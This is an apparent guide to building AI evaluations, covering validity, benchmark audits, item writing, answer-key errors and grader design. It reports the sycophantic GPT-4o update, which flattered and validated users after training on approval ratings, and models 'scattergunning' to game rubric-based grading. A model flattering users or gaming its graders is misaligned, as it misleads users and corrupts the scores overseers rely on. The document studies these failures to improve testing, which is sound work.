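The tester still has to choose where to look for the behaviour. Wallach and colleagues contrast two populations of conversations for their chatbot. To learn how likely a typical user is to meet demeaning text, the tester should sample ordinary conversations. To build defences, she may learn more from conversations in which people try to provoke such text. She can infer little about one population from a score on the other.

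Ordinary conversations are hard to get before launch. Testers can't simply replay messages that users sent to an older system, because users wrote their later messages in response to that system's replies. Many researchers simulate users with a second model, but somebody then has to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

The shop has a year of tickets. Suppose 95% are routine and 5% are disputes. A random sample of 100 would contain about five disputes, which is too few to learn much from, so the tester takes 50 of each. The agent passes 48 of the routine tickets and 30 of the disputes. Its raw score is 78%, but disputes make up half of this sample and only 5% of the shop's tickets. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 94%. The 94% estimates how often the agent will be right overall, but the shop should use the 60% to decide whether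 the agent should handle disputes. Support staff can list the kinds of dispute, but getting the weights right takes the ticket records and some training in sampling.

Test authors can also leave out a whole side of a job without noticing. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes a human resources employee who must work out the official start date for a group of staff after a merger. The task may be trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and several people, and some of it is confidential or contradictory. A typical benchmark would supply the facts and ask for the date. Of the 522 prominent benchmarks examined in the paper, only 118 (23%) claimed to include any organisational conditions of this kind. Two of the paper's four authors work at Mercor, which supplies AI companies with expert-made training data and tests, so they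 have an interest in demand for new benchmarks.

### What a score can support

Before running an evaluation, its author should write down the claim that a good score would justify. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues asked 19 people in research, product development and policy how they use benchmarks. Participants in all three fields were comfortable using scores to compare models, for instance to check whether a new version had got worse. Those in product and policy were much less willing to conclude from a score that a model was good enough. One participant compared a benchmark to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health.

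Low scores therefore tended to matter more than high ones, because a bad result could stop work on a model while a good one did not guarantee its release. Participants differed on how much even a bad score mattered. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project, while a software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. All the participants were in the United States, and the interviewers recruited them through their networks, referrals and social media, so the study is better evidence of how people reason than of how many reason that way.

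Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether a score measures what its author claims, and different people are suited to judging them. Anyone can judge *face validity*, whether the definition and test look reasonable. *Content validity*, whether they cover the important parts of the concept, usually takes someone who knows the subject. Four more kinds need data analysis. Scores should agree with sound measures of the same thing (*convergent validity*) and differ from measures of other things (*discriminant validity*). For example, a score for demeaning text should differ from a score for hostility, because text can be hostile without demeaning a group. Scores should also fit what people already know about the concept (*hypothesis validity*) and predict related facts outside the test (*predictive validity*). *Consequential validity* concerns how using the test affects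 people. A company that used the score to suppress demeaning text might also block advice for a disabled person writing about her own life.

For helpfulness, discriminant validity deserves particular attention. If scores rise whenever the agent becomes more agreeable, the test may be measuring agreeableness.

Wallach and colleagues support their procedure with arguments and examples, not with a trial of whether teams that follow it build better tests. They concede that better measurement won't automatically improve how companies build AI or how governments regulate it. They say a team that has no time to work with social scientists can follow the steps alone, but they think it should probably consult some if the stakes are high, especially when defining the concept and checking the result.

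A policy researcher in Hardy and colleagues' study thought it very hard to test a task that one can't do oneself, so he built tools that let domain experts change a rubric and see how the grades changed. The experts could then discover what their own definition implied without writing code.

### What the authors of 445 benchmarks did

Bean and colleagues audited how often published benchmarks take these steps. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A language model screened out unsuitable papers, and 29 expert reviewers checked the rest by hand, leaving 445. One reviewer coded each paper, and the team had a random 46 reviewed twice. Agreement on those was about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is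 perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested, so about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, because people disagree about what some terms mean, such as "harmlessness", and anyone who tests for them has to choose a meaning. But readers need to know which meaning a paper uses, and about a fifth of the papers gave no definition.

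The benchmarks often used convenience sampling. In 12% of them, all the items came from readily available datasets, and another 27% relied partly on such data. Only 17% used random sampling for any of their items, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

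Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Authors should:

1. define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately if it has several;
2. keep other abilities, such as following a fussy answer format, from affecting the score;
3. choose items that represent the whole task;
4. acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse;
5. prepare for models having seen the items in training;
6. use statistics to compare models;
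7. analyse the errors that models make;
8. explain why the score is a valid measure of the phenomenon.

They try these out on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Its creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would label each problem by how much of each it demands, because a wrong answer doesn't otherwise show whether the model misread the question or couldn't reason through it. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but want more clarity from anyone who uses it to discuss logical reasoning in general.

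The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, and it doesn't examine whether benchmarks with clear definitions predict a model's behaviour better than those without. Most of its recommendations apply sound measurement practice to AI, and its audit is good evidence that many authors don't follow that practice.

### Making do

Data scientists have long faced a similar problem when they choose what a predictive model should predict. A hospital may want to find patients with high "healthcare need", which nobody records, so the data scientist needs a stand-in such as the cost of their care. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about such choices. The participants started from the data they had, whereas most textbooks on measurement start from a concept and collect data to fit it.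 They tried one stand-in, looked at the result, then swapped it for another or combined several. The paper calls this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with what is at hand.

They weighed validity against predictive accuracy, simplicity, cost and how easily others could reuse the measure. They were often flexible about validity but stricter about accuracy. One would not continue with a project that scored below 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They may have been more flexible about validity because it has no comparable score.

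Improvising can be sensible. One participant, who worked on a mathematics tutor, made do with existing data rather than ask for more student test scores. The stakes were low, and the participant thought extra tests would take time from a crowded school calendar. But improvising can also go wrong. A team building an essay scorer adopted the most prominent metric in the literature and got a model that never awarded the top mark of six. This made the model more accurate overall, but some students refused to accept it and wrote 30 or more attempts at an essay. The team's measure didn't account for whether an excellent essay could get full marks, which mattered a great deal to students.

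Something similar seems to happen in AI safety. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. None of them used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on constantly changing internal tests, which drew on user logs, user feedback and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Four of the five had not updated their own benchmarks since publication, and several didn't know whether anyone used them. One complained that a good or bad score on a safety benchmark has no clear consequences, which suggests that nobody had settled what claim the score was supposed to support.

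Five interviews can show that a practice exists and how people explain it, but they provide very little evidence of how common it is. If only half of all developers avoided published benchmarks, five chosen at random would all do so about 3% of the time. So even if everyone in a random sample of five avoided them, the true share could be little more than half. The interviewers also found these five developers mainly through their own networks and social media, so the sample wasn't random.

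Li and colleagues suggest that safety evaluation may begin with a rigorous theory, which evaluators should then revise based on what happens in use. This fits the procedure of Wallach and colleagues, who expect cost and feasibility to force changes to a definition. It still makes sense to write the definition down first, so that people can see what they are changing.

### What OpenAI's testers noticed

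A company can know about a problem and still not test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o because of good test results, despite its testers' unease, but it had no evaluation for sycophancy that could affect the launch. By OpenAI's account, its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance.

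The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, whereas sycophancy affects ordinary ones. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the rewards in training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test was therefore checking for the same user approval that the model had been partly trained to win. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

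OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Besides changing its launch rules, the company planned an early trial for volunteers. By August it was also measuring sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

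OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. The system card doesn't make clear whether the same grader produced both this score and the test results. If it did, the model may partly have learned what that grader scores as sycophancy. OpenAI later added a separate evaluation set for emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which describes work with more than 170 mental health experts.

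Reports conflict on what the testers said. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic, but managers approved it because users came back more often. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, the testers identified the problem but lacked the authority to stop the launch, which a company can fix by changing who may block a release. If OpenAI is right, the testers sensed that something was wrong, but nobody defined it. More authority won't help testers who can't say what is wrong. They need someone to help them find examples and describe the pattern.

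On either account, experienced designers noticed something that the numbers didn't show. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule them, though this is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, but it reports the testers' verdict on only this one, so we don't know how often they were right. The case also doesn't show whether designers would have written a good test for sycophancy, since OpenAI's account describes them only as testers.

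### One decider or many

When colleagues disagree about a definition, somebody has to settle it. In hamel.dev's *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025), the consultant Hamel Husain advises engineers and product managers to start by examining failures together. Engineers catch problems such as a search that returned the wrong document, and product managers catch answers that would confuse a user. Over time, he thinks, the team should lean towards a "benevolent dictator", a domain expert or product manager who understands what users need. This person should judge outcomes, such as whether the customer now has an appointment, rather than whether a particular software call succeeded. Husain gives no data to support this practical advice. Like TREC's use of one assessor per topic, having a single decider helps keep judgments consistent.

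Two developers interviewed by Li and colleagues differed on how to treat disagreement among raters. One had built a mental health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He treated this as a problem to overcome, with training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of rating. The other thought a safety benchmark should capture such disagreement, because people in different parts of the world may have different stereotypes in mind. Bean and colleagues similarly advise reporting the variation in subjective ratings instead of reducing it to a single value.

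Suppose ten members of a social group read two replies from a chatbot. All ten find the first reply harmless, while six find the second harmless and four find it demeaning. A majority vote would pass both replies, and a single expert might too, but anyone deciding whether to release the chatbot should know that four people found the second reply demeaning.

The right approach depends on why people disagree. If two support agents disagree because the policy doesn't say whether to count days from purchase or delivery, the shop needs a clearer policy, and one person can write it. If psychiatrists understand a definition but still disagree about what harms a patient, one person's verdict would only hide the disagreement. A team can often tell these cases apart by collecting independent ratings, clarifying the definition and then collecting ratings again. It should keep the first set, because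 people who agree after a group discussion may have deferred to a senior colleague.

Even if a team keeps all the ratings, someone must still choose whom to ask and how many objections should block a release. At the shop this can be the head of customer service, who knows the policy and answers for the results. It is much less clear who should decide for a chatbot with users all over the world. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users when it withdrew the sycophantic update. It conceded that no single default personality could suit them all, and said it was looking for ways to bring broader, democratic feedback into the choice.

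## Writing the test items

Suppose that, once the shop has settled what good help means, one experienced support agent writes all the test cases. She puts every approved refund on day 12 and every refused one on day 45, because those numbers came to mind. An AI agent that wrongly believes the refund limit is 40 days will pass every case. The customers in her cases always open with their order number, because she always asks for it. None of them wants to return a gift, because a colleague handles gifts.

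Any of these habits would be harmless in a single item, but over a hundred items they limit what the score can measure. Medical examiners have an easy way to avoid forgetting the gifts. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide to multiple-choice examinations, recommends writing a blueprint before any questions, listing the content areas and how much each should contribute to the test. A blueprint would probably not have caught the problem with day 45, because the author had covered refusals but hadn't varied them.

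Authors also give away answers through the length of the options. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, collected four sets of four-option reading questions, and the right options tended to be longer than the wrong ones. Choosing by length alone gave the right answer 32% to 34% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

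Other item writers assume that everyone reads a word as they do. *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments* (Karthikeyan, O'Connor and Hu, 2019) describes a survey of 70 British medical examiners who wrote or approved exam questions. Asked what "always" means in a question, 51 said 100% of the time, but three said 80%.

### Models that recognised the author

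*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) measured how strongly items can reflect who wrote them, using three datasets that crowdworkers had written to train and test language models. A few people had written most of the items. In OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 items, and one person wrote 24% of them.

The researchers first gave BERT, an early language model, the ID number of the worker who wrote each item. The ID contains no information about the item's subject, so it can improve accuracy only if the worker has habits that a model can exploit. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could have been due to chance.

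BERT could also identify who wrote an item from its text alone. For the five people who wrote the most CommonsenseQA items, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 means no missed or false identifications. It scored below 0.5 on MNLI, a far larger dataset in which each writer contributed a smaller share.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained BERT on some authors' items and tested it on other authors' items. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of authors they tried. On the other two datasets, it was lower for some groups and higher for others. Some people write harder questions, which could also lower accuracy. To check for this, the researchers moved a small share of a productive author's items into the training data. If the items were only harder, accuracy on the rest should have changed little.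 It rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MNLI.

Researchers trained BERT on one part of a dataset and tested it on another. Most developers no longer use public benchmarks this way, but the problem could return wherever the same people write both training data and tests. Mercor, for example, sells AI companies both. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the two, and a company that buys both from one supplier could require this in the contract.

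### Five authors and 500 items

Authors affect the precision of a score even when the model has never seen their work. In a hypothetical test, five authors write 100 items each, and a model passes half of the 500. If the items were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points.

Suppose that a model's results on two items by the same author have a correlation of only 0.05. If the model scores 50% overall, its underlying pass rate varies between authors with a standard deviation of about 11 points. It might pass 40% of one author's items and 60% of another's.

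Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If each author writes *m* items and the correlation is *ρ*, it is

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* = 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95.

Dividing 500 by 5.95 gives an effective sample of about 84 items. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 5.95, from 2.2 points to about 5.5.

The shop might ask the same five people for more items, but this would hardly help. The figures below still use a correlation of 0.05 and a score of 50%.

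| Authors | Items each | Total items | Effective items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 84 | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 91 | 5.2 points |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 256 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 345 | 2.7 points |

With five writers, the standard error can't fall below 5 points, however many items they write. Wei's advice to have at least 1,000 items is therefore incomplete without a recommended number of writers.

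The correction applies when the score is meant to show how the model would do on items that other, similar authors might have written. It doesn't apply when only those 500 items matter, as in a regression suite. It also overstates the error if each author deliberately covered a different topic, because the differences between authors' items may then come from the topics, which the shop can weight by how often they come up.

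In a comparison of two models on the same items, an author who writes easy questions helps both models, so much of the author effect cancels out. The correlation to use is that of the item-by-item differences between the models, which may be much smaller. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, and five authors are too few to estimate it well. Estimating it at all requires a record of who wrote each item.

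### Teaching a crowd to write

Crowdsourcing sites are the easiest place to find large numbers of question writers, who usually have no training. Nangia and colleagues ran a randomised trial on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to see how best to organise these writers. Each worker read short passages and wrote two multiple-choice questions about each. One group did only this, while a second also explained what made each question hard.

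The other two groups took a tutorial and then went through three practice rounds. Writers got feedback after each round, and only the better ones continued. About a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round. Three experienced researchers graded the practice work in one group, while crowdworkers who had done well took over most of the grading in the other.

Each group produced around 1,500 questions. The researchers then measured how much better people did than two language models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. The gaps below are for questions on which all the human checkers agreed.

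| Group | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 |
| Writing with explanations | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 |
| Feedback from crowdworkers | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 |
| Feedback from researchers | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $3.76 |

Feedback from researchers worked best, and it was cheaper than feedback from the crowd, even at $4.23 with the researchers' time included. It also seems to have reduced clues that give away the answer. A model given the passage and the options, but not the question, got 70% of the writing-only group's items right and 52% of those from the group that researchers had taught. The crowd graders were less useful, probably because they disagreed so much. Their agreement was 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

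Asking for explanations helped little. In a sample of 100 explanations, nearly half were copies or near-copies of others, and almost all of those were empty remarks such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question."

The advantage of expert feedback is less clear without the filter for agreement. On a random sample of questions, UnifiedQA's gap was 3.0 points for the researcher-taught group and 3.3 for the writing-only group. People also disagreed more about the researcher-taught group's answers. Writers who try to be subtle seem to produce more ambiguous questions along with the hard ones, so somebody has to remove the ambiguous ones. The trial also can't separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, because the final writers might have been good from the start.

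Two older datasets were harder than any of the four. Their makers had told crowdworkers what types of question to write, such as ones about cause or time. The datasets also used different source texts, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference in difficulty. Still, the trial suggests that researchers can add a lot without writing the items themselves, by deciding what kinds of item the test needs, then teaching and selecting the people who write them.

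### Trained and untrained examiners

Mechanical Turk workers are not experts in any particular subject. The closest evidence on whether training helps subject experts comes from medical schools, where lecturers and practising doctors write exam questions alongside their main jobs.

Jozefowicz and colleagues (2002) examined 555 questions from three American medical schools. Raters gave significantly higher quality scores to questions by writers trained by the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which sets national exams, than to those by untrained writers. The raters had NBME training too, so they may have favoured questions that followed the rules they had learned. Karthikeyan and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because they define a good question partly as one that follows accepted guidelines. But that definition makes the result somewhat circular. It shows that trained writers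 follow the rules better, but not whether their questions are better at identifying competent students. The writers also weren't randomly assigned to training, and those who sought it out may already have cared more about exams.

Training studies that looked at students' answers support the same conclusion. After 25 new staff at King Saud University in Saudi Arabia attended a workshop, their questions were better at separating strong students from weak ones. *Effectiveness of longitudinal faculty development programs on MCQs items writing skills* (Abdulghani et al., 2017) then tracked repeated workshops there between 2012 and 2015. Flaws became less common and the questions separated students better, with larger improvements each year. The study had no comparison group, and some staff may have joined or left while it ran.

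A single short course may not be enough. Staff at another Saudi university, who attended a workshop studied in *Efficacy of Faculty Development Training Workshops (FDTWs) on Writing High-Quality Multiple-Choice Questions*, thought lasting improvement would require a series of workshops, though this is only their opinion. Written guidelines alone may not be enough either. In a 2002 study by Downing, about one in three questions on a basic science exam was flawed even though guidelines were available.

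Flawed questions can change who passes. In Downing's *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (2005), three raters classified the questions on four medical school exams without seeing how students had done on them. Between 36% and 65% of the questions on each exam broke at least one standard rule for writing questions. These questions were up to 15 percentage points harder than sound questions on the same material. Across the four exams, 646 students passed on the sound questions and 575 on the flawed ones, 11% fewer.

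Downing gives these two figures as 53% and 47%. They look like pass rates but may not be, because dividing each count by the sum of the two gives exactly the same percentages. The difference in pass rates ranged from 1 point in favour of the flawed questions to 35 points against them, with a median of 3.5.

The flaws had little effect on the exams' reliability, so consistent scores would have given a medical school no warning.

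The rules on clear wording and a single defensible answer apply to almost any task in an AI evaluation. Rules about plausible wrong answers don't apply to the many evaluations that have no answer options, such as tests of coding agents. The evidence on training probably carries over, because a lawyer or nurse who writes items for an AI company, like a doctor who writes exam questions, knows the subject, has little time, and may never have learned how to write a test.

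### Exam rules applied to AI benchmarks

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice AI benchmarks against 19 rules that educators have used for about two decades. The rules require a clear question and one right answer, and they forbid giveaways, such as a question whose grammar fits only one of the options. Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more of these rules, and in seven of the 12 benchmarks more than 90% of the questions seem to do so.

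These figures are rough. The best single model's chance-corrected agreement with a human labeller was 0.53 for questions from AI benchmarks and 0.33 for questions from student exams. Some of the rules also suit students better than models. For instance, educators discourage "none of the above", but it can help test whether a model rejects every option when all of them are wrong.

The audit is one of the few sources that bear directly on who should write items, because its benchmarks came from different kinds of author. Benchmarks drawn from student exams had far fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or models. The average question in HellaSwag, which a model generated, broke about eight of the 19 rules. SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from language models, had the fewest flaws of the benchmarks not taken from exams. Researchers wrote TruthfulQA, and about 97% of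 its questions broke at least two rules, but one benchmark isn't enough to judge researchers as a group. The benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, which may explain some of the difference in flaws.

Exam questions are more often online, for example on flashcard and tutoring sites, so a model may have memorised them in training. TruthfulQA has the same problem, with 47% of its questions online.

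The commonest flaws were:

- an ambiguous question;
- a question that asks for something indirectly;
- unclear language;
- grammar that doesn't match between the question and the options;
- wrong options that nobody would choose.

The audit also looked for shortcuts that let a model answer without reading the question. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only one related to drinks, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge. To tell these apart, Balepur and colleagues had models guess the missing question. On TruthfulQA, models chose the right option without the question 83% of the time, but only 6% of the items still counted as having a shortcut once the researchers excluded those where the guessed question matched the real one. An author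 who deletes every item that a model can answer from the options alone would therefore discard many good ones.

Ten language models, including GPT-5, then took the tests. They averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Scores were lower on the flawed questions in all 11 benchmarks that contained both kinds, as they were in Downing's exams. However, hard subjects may simply need longer and more awkward questions.

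Removing the flawed questions also changed the ranking. GPT-5 fell from first to second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less. The top three had been within about 1.5 points of each other, so the flaws matter most when choosing between models of similar ability and would hardly affect a choice between the best model and the worst.

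People who revise a benchmark can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. It includes extra wrong options that a language model wrote. The share of questions with an implausible wrong option rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", and one of the new wrong options is "does not change". Models score lower on MMLU-Pro, but in cases like this a lower score doesn't measure their knowledge of chemistry.

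### Experts in a hurry

Following the 19 rules would not reveal a wrong answer. That takes knowledge of the subject, so one might expect a test written by experts to be free of wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a good case for checking this. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. They competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors by name.

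FutureHouse, which builds AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse has published a smaller set of questions that it considers sound.

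The figure applies only to chemistry and biology, and published studies can be wrong or disagree with each other. But if the figure is even roughly right, a chemist who answered all of these questions correctly might score little more than 70%. A model that scored higher would have to be repeating some of the mistakes in the answer key.

Selecting for hard questions can produce this kind of error even when the question writers are careful. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a model can answer 90% of the sound ones. The organisers want a difficult test, so they keep only the questions that the model appears to fail. They keep 95 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because the model's answer to a faulty question doesn't match the key even when it is right. About a third of the finished test is faulty, although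 only 5% of the original questions were. This may explain some of the errors in a benchmark that its makers wanted to be as hard as possible.

Scale AI describes how the makers used models with web search to find questions that might be easy to look up. People then reviewed these, removed the ones whose answers were easy to find by searching, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. This helps with one threat to the test's validity, but a question that can't be looked up can still have the wrong answer in its key. That error may even be harder to catch, since a reviewer can't look up the answer either.

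The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a version with 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, they cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities and divided them equally between reasoning and knowledge. The division makes a score easier to interpret, because a model might reason well but lack an obscure fact. Scores on HLE-Diamond aren't directly comparable with scores on the original version.

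Anyone who hires experts to write questions should also pay a second expert to answer each one without seeing the key. The second expert can expose a wrong answer that the question's author would defend. With a budget of 1,000 expert-hours, 500 questions that each get an hour of writing and an hour of checking are probably worth more than 1,000 unchecked ones. A prize for difficult questions should also require them to pass this check.

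### Tasks from people's own work

Experts can also supply tasks from their jobs instead of exam questions. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations. A model gets a task with reference files and has to produce finished files. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, three language models take turns judging pairs of submissions without knowing which model made them. Because these tasks have no single correct answer, the author can't supply a wrong one, but the results depend much more on the grading.

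Expertise in a profession doesn't include knowledge of the software that runs the test. Some of GDPval's Microsoft Office files had missing or malformed parts, and LibreOffice, a free alternative to Office, could not open them. The files may well have worked on the computers where they were made. Artificial Analysis repaired them without changing their visible content. Unrepaired files could have made a model fail an accounting task for reasons unrelated to accounting. An engineer should therefore run each task in the test software before anyone trusts a score, even when an expert wrote the task.

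Other recent benchmarks involve professionals at different stages. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a model's code change is good enough for an open-source maintainer to accept. Maintainers, who make that decision in their normal work, helped Cognition write the test. Terminal-Bench-Science takes its tasks from real scientific practice, and experts select and review each one.

Such tasks take a lot of work to prepare, so these benchmarks are small. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks across five areas of science, with only eight in the earth sciences. The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, an average of five for each occupation. How good a model looks at a whole occupation can therefore depend on what a few people consider a typical task. This matters more for claims about a single occupation, such as nursing or accounting, than for the overall score. Anyone making such a claim should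 collect more tasks from that occupation, written by people from different workplaces.

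## Writing the rubric and the grader

Once the shop has its test items, someone must decide which replies pass. A customer who asks for a refund on day 31 might get a curt refusal, a kind refusal or an offer to ask the manager, and the grader should score each kind of reply consistently every time the test runs. A support agent may see at a glance which reply is best but still struggle to write down her standard so that code, a model or another person can apply it.

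### Code, models and people

Code graders are fast, cheap to run and usually consistent. They suit facts that the system records, such as whether a customer received a $60 refund. But they fail valid answers that their author didn't foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the policy, but the grader marked it as a failure. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, the instructions could call for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location.

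A model grader handles unexpected answers better and can judge tone, but it costs more. Its grades may change between runs or after a slight rewording of its instructions, so people have to check a sample of them. Human experts can judge almost anything in their field, but they are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for disputed cases and for checking the other graders.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners build graders and divide the work in much this way. The practitioners generally wanted code to check formats, counts and required phrases, and models to judge criteria that one of them called "fuzzy". One participant chose a model whenever no suitable Python function came to mind immediately. Several admitted that code was better than they were at checking some criteria, such as word limits.

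The last column below is a judgement about who can specify each kind of grader.

| Grader | Suits | Typical mistake | Who can specify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Recorded outcomes, formats, counts | Fails a valid answer that nobody foresaw | An engineer, after someone who knows the field has listed the acceptable outcomes |
| Model with a rubric | Tone, clarity and other qualities of open-ended answers | Passes an answer that only looks like what the rubric asks for | A domain expert or designer, with a specialist to compare its grades with people's |
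| Person | New or disputed cases, checks on other graders | Applies a private standard, or gets tired | A domain expert, with written guidance and graded examples |

The shop's rubric line about empathy shows why the second row needs two people. A model grading against it might pass any reply that contains "I'm so sorry". A designer could replace the line with "acknowledges that the kettle arrived broken before asking for details", which is much easier to grade consistently. But a reply can do that and still be cold, so someone has to check whether the replies that pass are the ones customers find kind.

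Models being tested can also exploit a rubric. Mercor (2026) found that "scattergunning" was influencing scores on APEX-Agents, its benchmark of professional work. The term presumably means offering several answers in the hope that one satisfies the rubric. The company had its domain experts audit the tasks three times, introduced a new model grader that gives scattergunned rubric items zero, and told the models being tested not to scattergun. The last change makes the scores fairer, but the benchmark can no longer show whether a model would scattergun without that instruction.

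*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could replace expert labellers when given the same written guidelines. It used 1,000 labelling tasks from finance, law and biomedicine for which human experts had already agreed on the right labels. Four models matched the experts between 64% and 69% of the time on average. They matched about 85% of the labels in one legal dataset and only about 45% in the other. Telling the models to reason step by step slightly lowered the average for all four.

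These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would very probably do better. But the difference between the two legal datasets is a good reason to test a model grader on the kind of material it will grade.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the support agent and a model grader each judge the tone of 100 replies, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They agree on 88 replies, passing 84 and failing 4. This is only 6 percentage points better than chance, because two graders who each passed 90% of replies at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

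*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

The model caught only four of the ten replies that the support agent marked as failing, and catching bad replies is the reason for having a grader. A useless grader that passed every reply would agree with her on 90 replies, two more than the model did, but its kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 90%.

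Kappa depends on how common failures are. If each grader passed half the replies and they still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. The shop should report all four counts (both pass, both fail, and the two kinds of disagreement) along with kappa. It should also collect more bad replies before it checks the grader, since ten failures are too few to distinguish a grader that catches 40% of failures from one that catches 60%.

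Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. In another of their experiments, Tseng and colleagues had three models compare labels and reasons for up to two rounds. Agreement rose to nearly perfect on a multi-rater version of kappa. Accuracy also rose, but by less than it could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when another model had the right one, and the others sometimes abandoned correct labels.

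### How grader errors distort a comparison

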